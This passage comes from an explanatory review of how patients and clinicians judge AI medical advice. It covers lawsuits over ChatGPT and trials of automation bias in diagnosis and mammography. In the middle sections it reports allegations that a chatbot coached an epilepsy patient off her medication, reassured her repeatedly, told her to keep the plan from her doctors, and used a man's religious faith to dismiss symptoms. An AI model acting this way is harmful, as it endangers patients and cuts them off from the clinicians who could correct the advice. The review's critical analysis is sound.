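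The study shows that many users feel better able to judge their symptoms, but nobody checked whether their judgements were right. Someone a chatbot had wrongly reassured could feel calm and well informed, and get a high score. Everyone surveyed had also seen a health professional in the previous six months, so the study missed people who avoided doctors altogether because of what a chatbot told them.

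### The man who replaced table salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man who acted on what he read, unlike the people in the rating experiments, who had nothing at stake. He was 60, had no psychiatric history, and came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he said he took no medicines or supplements. A blood test seemed to show too much chloride, but bromide can register as chloride on that test, and with advice from poison control the doctors concluded that he probably had bromism (bromide poisoning). He developed hallucinations and tried to escape, and the hospital held him against his will. He recovered over three weeks.

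As he improved, he told the doctors that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

Laboratory tests confirmed the poisoning, with his blood bromide more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. What ChatGPT told him is much less certain, because his doctors never saw the conversation. According to Eichenberger and colleagues, he had read there that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they later asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer also included bromide. ChatGPT noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning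 and did not ask why they wanted to know.

Some news reports are more definite. Digital Trends says the man "was told to swap table salt for sodium bromide". Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* also says ChatGPT suggested the swap, and adds that the doctors got the same result when they asked about removing chloride from the diet. The question Eichenberger and colleagues report asking did not mention diet. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) says the *New York Post*'s headline sensationalised the case.

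The missing conversation would show whether the mistake lay in ChatGPT's answer or in how the man used it. The answer was dangerous if it recommended bromide as a seasoning. But if ChatGPT was answering a general question about chemistry, its statement may have been true, and the man made the error when he applied it to food. That error would reflect a gap in AI literacy, because he did not realise that the chatbot might be answering a different question from the one he had in mind.

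Knowing that bromide is toxic is part of health literacy, and it would have protected him in either case. His nutrition studies did not teach him this and may have given him the confidence to experiment. The chatbot's design probably contributed too. Eichenberger and colleagues presume that a medical professional would have asked why he wanted to replace chloride. A chatbot that asked the same question could have learned that he planned to eat the substitute.

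When the case became public, OpenAI referred Live Science to its service terms, which state that its products are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition (*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*). The company also said it was training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice.

### The death of Bowen Wan

Far more of the conversation survives in the case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had severe epilepsy. She died in February 2026 after tapering off lamotrigine, the medicine that controlled her seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October, alleging that the company's GPT-4o model guided her off the medicine.

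*The New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026). The *Times* found that the chatbot had drawn up schedules for stopping the drug and repeatedly supported her decision to stop. As the dose fell, Wan described confusion, lost time and feelings like those of her past seizures. She expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, and the chatbot reportedly told her that she was "absolutely not to worry".

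City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that the medical examiner attributed Wan's death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told *The New York Times* that he would not have considered taking her off the drug, given her history, and that advising her to stop a medicine that was working would have been malpractice.

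Her parents also allege that ChatGPT told her not to mention the plan to her doctors, that it praised her for refusing a blood test that could have exposed it, and that OpenAI is responsible for her death. No court has yet tested these claims. This kind of death can happen to people who take their medicine as prescribed, although uncontrolled seizures make it more likely. According to the complaint, a test after her death found the drug at about a fifth of the lowest level at which it usually works. That result fits the parents' account but cannot prove it.

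OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". It said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention. The company removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February, a day after Wan is thought to have died.

As a software engineer, Wan probably knew more about computers than most ChatGPT users, though this doesn't show how well she understood ChatGPT's weaknesses. She noticed that something might be wrong, but she kept taking her doubts back to the chatbot that had helped make the plan. Asking again in a new conversation can expose an error if the answer changes, but asking in the same conversation is a much weaker check because the chatbot builds on what it has already said. Useful AI literacy would include knowing this and asking a pharmacist instead. If her parents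 are right that ChatGPT encouraged her to keep the plan from her doctors, it also steered her away from the people who could have corrected the plan.

She had strong reasons to want the chatbot to be right. She had lost her job at Amazon and feared that the drug was affecting her speech before job interviews. She also had only months to find a new employer or lose her immigration status, according to Guetta (2026), in Ynet's *Don't Tell the Doctor*. Someone under that pressure might continue with a plan even if they knew that chatbots make mistakes.

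If the reported messages are accurate, the model gave Wan dangerous advice, which is better documented than any gap in her understanding. The product could also have referred her to a doctor each time she expressed concern. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family's lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to set firmer limits. They point out that its published rules for model behaviour do not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on regulated medical advice carries less authority. A firm limit would have protected users whatever they knew about AI, but it might also prevent a chatbot from answering harmless questions about medicines.

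### Scott Winters's embolism

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, survived a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lung's arteries by blood clots, in July 2025. He sued OpenAI on 21 July 2026. The public account of what ChatGPT told him comes mainly from his complaint, so it is less well established than the account in Wan's case.

Winters says he first asked ChatGPT about subjects such as politics and the Bible, then came to rely on it for his health. According to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*, he shared laboratory results and scans with ChatGPT, and it diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. In June 2025 he had repeated spells of dizziness and unstable blood pressure. He alleges that ChatGPT told him to recover at home in a recliner and said his condition would not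 be serious until he had eight to ten more episodes. He followed this advice for weeks. On the morning of the embolism, he says, he asked whether tenderness in his groin was a reason to go to hospital, and ChatGPT reassured him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail".

According to the complaint, Winters's doctors concluded that his embolism had probably developed because he had kept still for so long. If so, ChatGPT's advice to rest helped cause it. But Winters has also said that he had symptoms of the embolism for six weeks, and that ChatGPT wrongly attributed them to something else. If the clots were already there when he first felt dizzy, the advice mainly delayed his treatment. Both could be partly true, since keeping still could have made existing clots worse, but a court would need his medical records to decide.

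In CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. The spokesperson also said that blaming chatbots alone for mishaps in people's own care is misguided and could discourage people from using helpful tools. Under OpenAI's terms of service, people use its output at their "sole risk".

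Such a warning applies to every answer ChatGPT gives, so it cannot help a user tell a safe answer from a dangerous one. It may also be less persuasive than a conversation that includes a diagnosis and a recovery plan. In Observer's *What Doctors Really Think of ChatGPT Health and A.I. Medical Advice* (2026), the physician Saurabh Gombar argues that AI companies should instead flag the answers that have little evidence behind them.

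Winters may well have lacked AI literacy. He alleges that ChatGPT stored details about his faith and later used them in its medical reassurance. A user who knew that chatbots can do this might have been warier of religious language in advice about groin pain. Winters may also have trusted ChatGPT over better advice from his wife, who had nursing experience. ChatGPT allegedly dismissed her concerns, according to *Florida pastor's lawsuit claims ChatGPT told him to stay in his recliner*, an article on the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy that relays the *New York Post*'s account of the complaint.

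If the complaint quotes the messages fairly, ChatGPT's advice was dangerous too. Without the full conversations, nobody outside the case can tell how often it also urged him to see a doctor, or what he left out when he described his symptoms.

The two lawsuits also show a limit of the rating experiments. Shekar and colleagues asked people to judge single answers from a source they had no history with. Wan and Winters had each used ChatGPT for at least a year, and it had built up information about their lives. No study described here has tested how well people judge a chatbot's medical advice after that much contact.

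### Harm that leaves no record

The bromide case is the main example in *The invisible risks of AI-generated health information*, published in *Nature Health* in October 2026. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) first released the paper as a preprint, *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey*. They argue that when a chatbot gives harmful advice, no record exists outside the company's platform, patients have nowhere to report it and no independent body measures the damage. A doctor's advice normally goes into the patient's notes, and doctors can report a drug's side effects to a regulator, but chatbots have no equivalent system.

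DeVerna and colleagues want AI companies to let users share their health conversations with doctors and to build better ways to report and investigate bad advice. They also want policymakers to consider holding the companies liable for bad advice, much as doctors are for malpractice, according to Independent en Español's *Revelan la aterradora razón por la que pedir consejos de salud*.

The bromide case supports only part of this argument. The man's doctors had identified bromism as the likely cause, from blood tests and advice from poison control, before he told them about ChatGPT. They could have reached the diagnosis sooner if he had mentioned the bromide when he arrived. News coverage of the paper suggests that not having the ChatGPT conversation made him harder to treat, but the main effect is that no one can tell whether ChatGPT was at fault.

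Wan's messages also survived, and a newspaper read them. So records of harmful advice often exist, but doctors and regulators don't see them unless the patient shares them or a family goes to court. This is a safety problem because a company could correct a fault before anyone outside learned how many people it had affected, and a regulator could not spot a pattern across hundreds of patients who each thought their case was unusual.

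For the same reason, nobody can work out a rate of harm from the known cases. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to an OpenAI figure reported by IBTimes UK, but there is no full count of those harmed. A case enters the public record only if somebody connects the harm to a chatbot and then publishes a case report, tells a journalist or files a lawsuit. If one in a million of those users came to serious harm each week, that would be about 300 people, and the three cases described here would be consistent with that figure or with one a hundred times smaller.

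Other available numbers don't show how well patients judge whether an answer is safe to follow. In a Canadian survey described in CTV News' *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources*, people who followed AI health advice were five times more likely than those who didn't to report a bad effect on their health as a result. A difference in that direction is almost guaranteed, because people who ignored the advice had little opportunity to be harmed by it. Respondents also decided for themselves whether the advice had caused any bad effect.

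Tests of chatbots measure errors, many of which do no harm. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots about subjects that attract misinformation, such as stem cells and nutrition. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026). The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates for ordinary questions would be lower.

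### Patients who use chatbots well

Benefits also go unrecorded. If a chatbot persuades someone having a heart attack to go to hospital, the hospital will record an ordinary emergency admission. Lawsuits and case reports will therefore make chatbots look more dangerous than they are on balance, even if all of them are accurate.

The evidence of benefit is mostly self-reported. In Ding and Wang's 48 interviews, Chinese patients described using AI to judge how serious their symptoms were, prepare questions for a doctor and understand the diagnosis afterwards. In the survey that followed, people who felt AI had helped them assess their illness also reported taking a more active part in consultations. The survey cannot show which came first, since patients who like to be involved may also be more likely to look things up.

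Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use chatbots. He argues that they are often better than the alternatives for people who struggle to afford or reach a doctor, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The article also reports that doctors who study AI can cite cases in which a chatbot gave lifesaving advice, but it does not say how many.

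Some users are wary of chatbots but still benefit from them. DT Next's *When chatbots turn doctors* describes Wendy Goldberg, a 79-year-old retired lawyer in Los Angeles who asked her doctor how much protein she should eat for her bones. The reply advised her to stop smoking, though she doesn't smoke, and to eat "adequate protein". She noticed that this answer did not fit her. ChatGPT, which she did not really trust, gave her a specific daily target.

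Jennifer Tucker, in Wisconsin, updates ChatGPT on her symptoms over days or weeks to see whether its advice changes. This could catch advice that no longer applies because her symptoms have changed, for example if she has developed a fever. It would be less likely to catch an error that the chatbot repeats each time.

Laypeople also catch some errors without training. Participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. In another of the study's experiments, labeling the AI's answers as written by a doctor increased trust in the high-accuracy answers but not in the low-accuracy ones. Perhaps participants sensed that something was wrong with the low-accuracy answers, even though they rated most of them as valid.

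## Clinicians who accept wrong advice

In experiments, doctors accept a good deal of wrong advice from AI, even though they can compare it with their own medical knowledge and so should be better than patients at catching mistakes. Researchers usually blame automation bias, meaning that doctors check a machine's advice too little.

*Black Box Warning*, an article about using LLMs in infectious disease consultations, cites an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. The idea comes from aviation. The article also describes a study of software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

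Those clinicians acted on a false statement, which is an error of commission. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that clinicians also make errors of omission, when they fail to act because the AI did not prompt them. For example, a radiologist might overlook a tumour that the AI did not mark. These errors may be harder to prevent because the clinician has no recommendation to question.

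### Why following wrong advice is not always automation bias

Suppose an AI suggests a blood clot in the lung for a patient who has pneumonia, and the doctor records that diagnosis. The doctor may have stopped thinking once the AI gave an answer, which would be automation bias. Or the doctor may have checked the suggestion carefully and found it convincing, as they would have if a senior colleague had made it. The doctor may also have suspected a clot before seeing the suggestion.

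Accepting advice with little checking can also be sensible. When an AI is usually right, a doctor who second-guesses it may overrule more right answers than wrong ones, as the wary user did in the invented set of 100 cases.

Besides counting the wrong answers that match the AI's, researchers need to know what the doctors would have decided without the AI and whether they checked less because the advice came from a machine.

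### The Lahore trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had already completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, the kind of training that people often propose as a remedy. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led the trial in the summer of 2025, and *NEJM AI* published it in 2026.

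Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the errors were meant to be subtle but important, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Using the AI was optional, and the physicians could also use their normal reference sources. About 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to the summary in NEJM Clinician.

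Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The group exposed to errors scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1% and 90.5%, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

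These two results overlap a good deal. MedPath's copy shows that the most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points in the main score, while each supporting finding or sensible next step earned at most one. Anyone who adopted a wrong top diagnosis therefore lost heavily on both measures. A reasonable second-best diagnosis earned 9 points, so the 18.3 gap in marks only roughly reflects the gap in how many physicians got the diagnosis right. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025), gave the top diagnosis just two points, and the main gap might have been a different size under that scheme.

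The averages appear to cover all six vignettes, only three of which contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would be about 23 points on the vignettes with errors. It would be even larger among the physicians who looked at the advice.

Physicians can still accept wrong advice after 20 hours of training, which everyone in the trial had completed. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

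The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the 14-point gap came from correct advice raising scores and how much from flawed advice lowering them. If these physicians would have scored 75% on their own, correct advice raised their scores by about 10 points and flawed advice lowered them by about 2, so most of the gap would come from the benefit of correct advice. If they would have scored 85% on their own, correct advice had no effect and the flawed advice caused the whole gap.

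### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong advice from a human colleague has the same effect. They say a doctor's trust in a source should depend on how accurate humans and AI are at the task. A doctor who follows a source that is usually right will sometimes accept wrong advice, and calling this a bias implies that the doctor should have done something else.

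All the advice in the trial came from ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether clinicians would have been as likely to accept the same wrong advice from a colleague. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same wrong diagnosis, telling one that it came from ChatGPT and the other that it came from an experienced colleague. A larger drop in the ChatGPT group's scores would be good evidence of automation bias in the strict sense, while an equal drop in both groups would give little reason to blame automation.

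The study also cannot show whether the physicians trusted ChatGPT more than they should have. The group exposed to errors received wrong advice in half the cases, which would justify a lot of suspicion. But the physicians did not know that, and their previous experience of GPT-4o had probably given them a better impression of the model. The errors were supposed to be identifiable, which counts against the physicians, but the study had no group that worked alone or was told to look for mistakes, so it is hard to know how easy the errors were to spot in practice.

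Older research gives Zwaan and colleagues some support. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review about diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, describes work on how physicians respond to diagnostic suggestions. The physicians accepted correct suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones, and the order in which they met correct and incorrect suggestions did not change how they treated later ones. If bad suggestions don't make doctors warier, they are not adjusting their trust to the accuracy of the source, and Zwaan and colleagues recommend that they do.

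The safety problem remains even if their reply is right about the psychology. Hospitals often rely on the doctor to catch the AI's errors, and that safeguard is weak if doctors miss them, whatever the reason. One model can also give the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors, far more than a mistaken colleague could mislead.

### What doctors would have done without the AI

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in 2026, comes closer to isolating the AI's influence. An AI suggested diagnoses by voice while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. The researchers also recorded what the AI would have suggested to physicians who did not receive its output. When the AI was wrong, physicians who received its suggestion reached the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for those who did not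 receive it.

The difference of 16.5 points could be due to chance. But if it is about right, roughly 40 of every 57 apparent cases of over-reliance were mistakes the physicians would have made anyway. An AI and a doctor can easily make the same mistake, since both work from the same misleading symptoms. Any experiment that counts only matching errors will therefore exaggerate the harm the AI did.

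Mammography has produced some of the largest effects. In *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI. They used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For the first ten mammograms the suggested category was always correct, and for the next 40 it was wrong 12 times. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category:

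| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with an accurate AI would not find out which of them could handle wrong suggestions.

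Knowledge of mammograms presumably protected the senior radiologists. The experiment did not compare radiologists by how much they knew about AI, so it provides little evidence about AI literacy. The radiologists also did not read the mammograms without AI, so some of the 12 with wrong suggestions may simply have been difficult. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 critical review, adds that the AI was simulated and that the figures should not be applied directly to practice. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the AI.

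A smaller study from July 2026 used a commercial product and did include unaided readings. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers examine mammograms alone and then again with the AI six weeks later. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The same people had read the same images both times, so poor eyesight or hard cases cannot explain the rise in errors of omission (missing cancers that the AI left unmarked).

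Chen and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on the image 0.44 times a second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it, and for slightly shorter periods. This is direct evidence of less searching, which the Lahore trial did not measure. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had been catching. Some readers may have looked at a tumour, seen that the AI had not marked it, and decided it was probably not cancer.

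Readers did not accept all of the AI's marks, though. When it wrongly marked something in a healthy breast, they were more likely to clear the patient than when they had read the image without the AI (39% compared with 21%). The product showed a score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. On one healthy mammogram, the AI's three marks scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on that image without the AI, and only two did with it.

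The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set, far more errors than a clinic would normally see. The study had only ten readers, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Chen and colleagues want manufacturers to set their products to miss fewer cancers, because readers seem better at dismissing false marks than at noticing cancers the AI left unmarked. This design change would slow reading, since readers took 34 seconds over images with four or more marks and 25 seconds over images with none.

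*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, assessed how they classified images separately from how they managed patients. Sometimes the AI's estimate of cancer risk conflicted with the image. Among cases that trainees had put in the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. Changing management after classifying the image correctly looks more like deference to the AI than like being fooled by a plausible argument.

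### Whether explanations help clinicians spot errors

If clinicians could see why an AI had reached its answer, they might notice when the reason was bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read patient vignettes and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. They assessed two vignettes alone and six with an AI. The AI's predictions were normal for three of those six patients and deliberately biased for the other three.

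One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray showing which areas had influenced the AI. In the University of Michigan article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith explain that the map for such a patient might highlight low bone density, a sign of age that has no bearing on pneumonia.

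| | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from an unaided accuracy of 73.0%, so here the wrong advice clearly did harm and did not merely fail to help. The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, which could be due to chance. Bad advice also lowered accuracy much more than good advice raised it. Without heat maps, the AI would have had to work normally for about four patients in five for clinicians to be as accurate overall as they were unaided.

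AI literacy may well have mattered in this experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. Every clinician knows that thin bones do not cause pneumonia, but they could use that knowledge only if they understood what the coloured patch on the X-ray meant. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A short lesson on reading heat maps might have helped, or a plain sentence saying that the prediction rested mainly on age. The experiment tried neither, so it is unclear whether the users knew too little or the explanation was badly designed.

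LLMs can explain their advice in sentences, which should be easier to follow. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone. The other two formats brought no clear improvement.

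Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find errors. Their own figures on how often radiologists agreed with GPT-4 give a less flattering picture:

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when diagnosis and explanation were both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Agreed when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

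For the list, agreement means agreeing with its first diagnosis. Radiologists who read a step-by-step argument for a wrong diagnosis agreed with it about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. The argument was better than the list, but it helped them spot errors no better than a bare answer did. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step explanations was no longer significant.

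Of the formats, the list of five diagnoses looks most like good medical practice, since doctors learn to consider several possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians may see a list as complete and stop thinking of other diagnoses. However, GPT-4 was wrong in only a handful of the 20 cases, so one or two unusual cases could have produced much of the difference.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more encouraging conclusion about doctors. In the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. The AI's answer came with a heat map, a set of similar images, an LLM's written explanation or no explanation. Whichever they saw, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. Laypeople had an easier task, telling melanoma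 from a harmless mole, but their accuracy fell by 21.1 points when an LLM explained a wrong answer.

In the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, physicians working without AI named the correct condition first in only 11.5% of cases, compared with 69.7% for laypeople. The physicians therefore had much less accuracy to lose, and a wrong suggestion could replace one wrong diagnosis with another without changing their score. A stable score would be weak evidence that clinical expertise is a "firewall", as Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes it.

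A similar problem affects how Xu and colleagues identified "deferential" participants, meaning those who never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. Each physician saw only two or three such cases. At 11.5% accuracy, about three-quarters of physicians would get every one wrong even without AI. Medical students were more often deferential than physicians by this measure, but they may have recognised fewer skin diseases.

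Explanations did not clearly improve the physicians' accuracy either. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with a prediction alone, though the difference between that and an LLM's explanation could be due to chance. The LLM's explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. That could be useful, since a doctor who feels unsure can order a test or ask a specialist.

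Whether physicians see the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis may matter more than the explanation that comes with it. Among physicians given LLM explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first than when they committed to a diagnosis first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that physicians decide before they see the AI's answer. This might protect them from its errors, but final accuracy was about the same in either order, and Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped physicians most when they arrived early. Physicians who have already settled on a diagnosis may be less willing to accept a correction.

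### Medical students

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, July 2026) reports a pilot exercise with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for one case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students with the weakest initial answers improved most.

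Hayden and colleagues found that students whose accuracy rose and students whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They interpret this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence, which would fit automation bias. But students rated only how much the AI had influenced them, not whether they thought it had improved their rankings. Those who changed their rankings because of the AI were right to say that it had influenced them.

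The 26 students who got worse are still a concern, since they had heard about AI's limitations in a lecture just beforehand. The lecture may have kept that number down, but there is no way to tell because every student attended it. No group looked at the case a second time without the chatbot, and some students might have changed their answers simply by thinking again.

### Wrong advice in working clinics

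In a real clinic, nobody deliberately adds errors to AI advice, and a doctor who is unsure can examine the patient again. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, reports a trial in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients at the clinics, to use electronic records with or without help from an LLM. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

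The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the AI improved the quality of clinical decisions. But patients were no better off in the short term. According to ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

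This result suggests that clinical officers did not routinely accept dangerous advice, because treatment would probably have failed for many more patients if they had. But the trial recorded only about 200 failures, so it could easily miss a rarer problem. If accepting wrong advice harmed one patient in a thousand, the AI group would have had only about five extra failures. The AI may also have prevented some failures while causing others, and the overall failure rate would not show either effect.

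To identify correct decisions that AI turned into wrong ones, researchers need to know what each clinician planned before the AI replied. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied two Nigerian clinics where health workers drafted a care plan for each real patient and could revise it after LLM feedback. On-site physicians saw the same patients and assessed the plans without knowing which ones had AI help, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. Researchers can therefore compare both versions of a plan with the findings of an independent examination.

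## Clinicians who reject correct advice or lose their own skill

Some clinicians reject correct AI advice, which is called under-reliance. Deskilling is a separate problem, in which clinicians who regularly work with AI get worse at working without it.

### Physicians who barely improved with GPT-4

In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

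The results cannot show whether the physicians saw right answers and rejected them, because they do not include how often GPT-4 gave a physician the right diagnosis. Goh and colleagues wrote and refined the prompt used when GPT-4 was tested alone, while the physicians had no training in prompting and wrote their own prompts. Some physicians may never have received answers as good as the ones that scored 92%. Their lack of prompting skill could be a gap in AI literacy, but Goh and colleagues point out that a hospital could also build a good prompt into its software.

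The scoring may have favoured GPT-4 too. Physicians earned points for listing the findings for and against each of three possible diagnoses. The correct final diagnosis was worth two points, the same as a complete list of the findings that supported one candidate. An LLM can fill in every box in seconds, but a doctor with an hour for six cases might leave some blank. GPT-4 also made only 18 attempts, three at each case, so its lead over physicians working without it could plausibly be from 2 to 30 points.

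Physicians who already used LLMs more than once a month scored about 5 points higher with GPT-4, while the others did not improve. The groups were too small to tell whether experience made the difference.

A later trial by an overlapping team had a better result, according to *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a news article from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In the trial, 92 physicians worked through five cases that called for decisions about tests and treatment. These decisions often have no single right answer because they involve costs, risks and what the patient wants. Physicians with a chatbot scored significantly higher than those without, and about as high as the chatbot alone. Their answers carried a risk of mild to moderate harm 3.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% for physicians without a chatbot.

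The physicians with the chatbot also spent nearly two minutes longer on each case. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Mitchell that the chatbot may simply have encouraged them to slow down and reflect. A third group, told to think for two more minutes without AI, would have helped test that explanation.

### How radiologists combine their own reading with the AI's

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, sometimes with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, and sometimes with both. The AI used only the X-ray and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's estimates did not.

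The radiologists did not ignore the AI, since their own estimates moved towards it. They became more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a model that can be written, in simplified form, as:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

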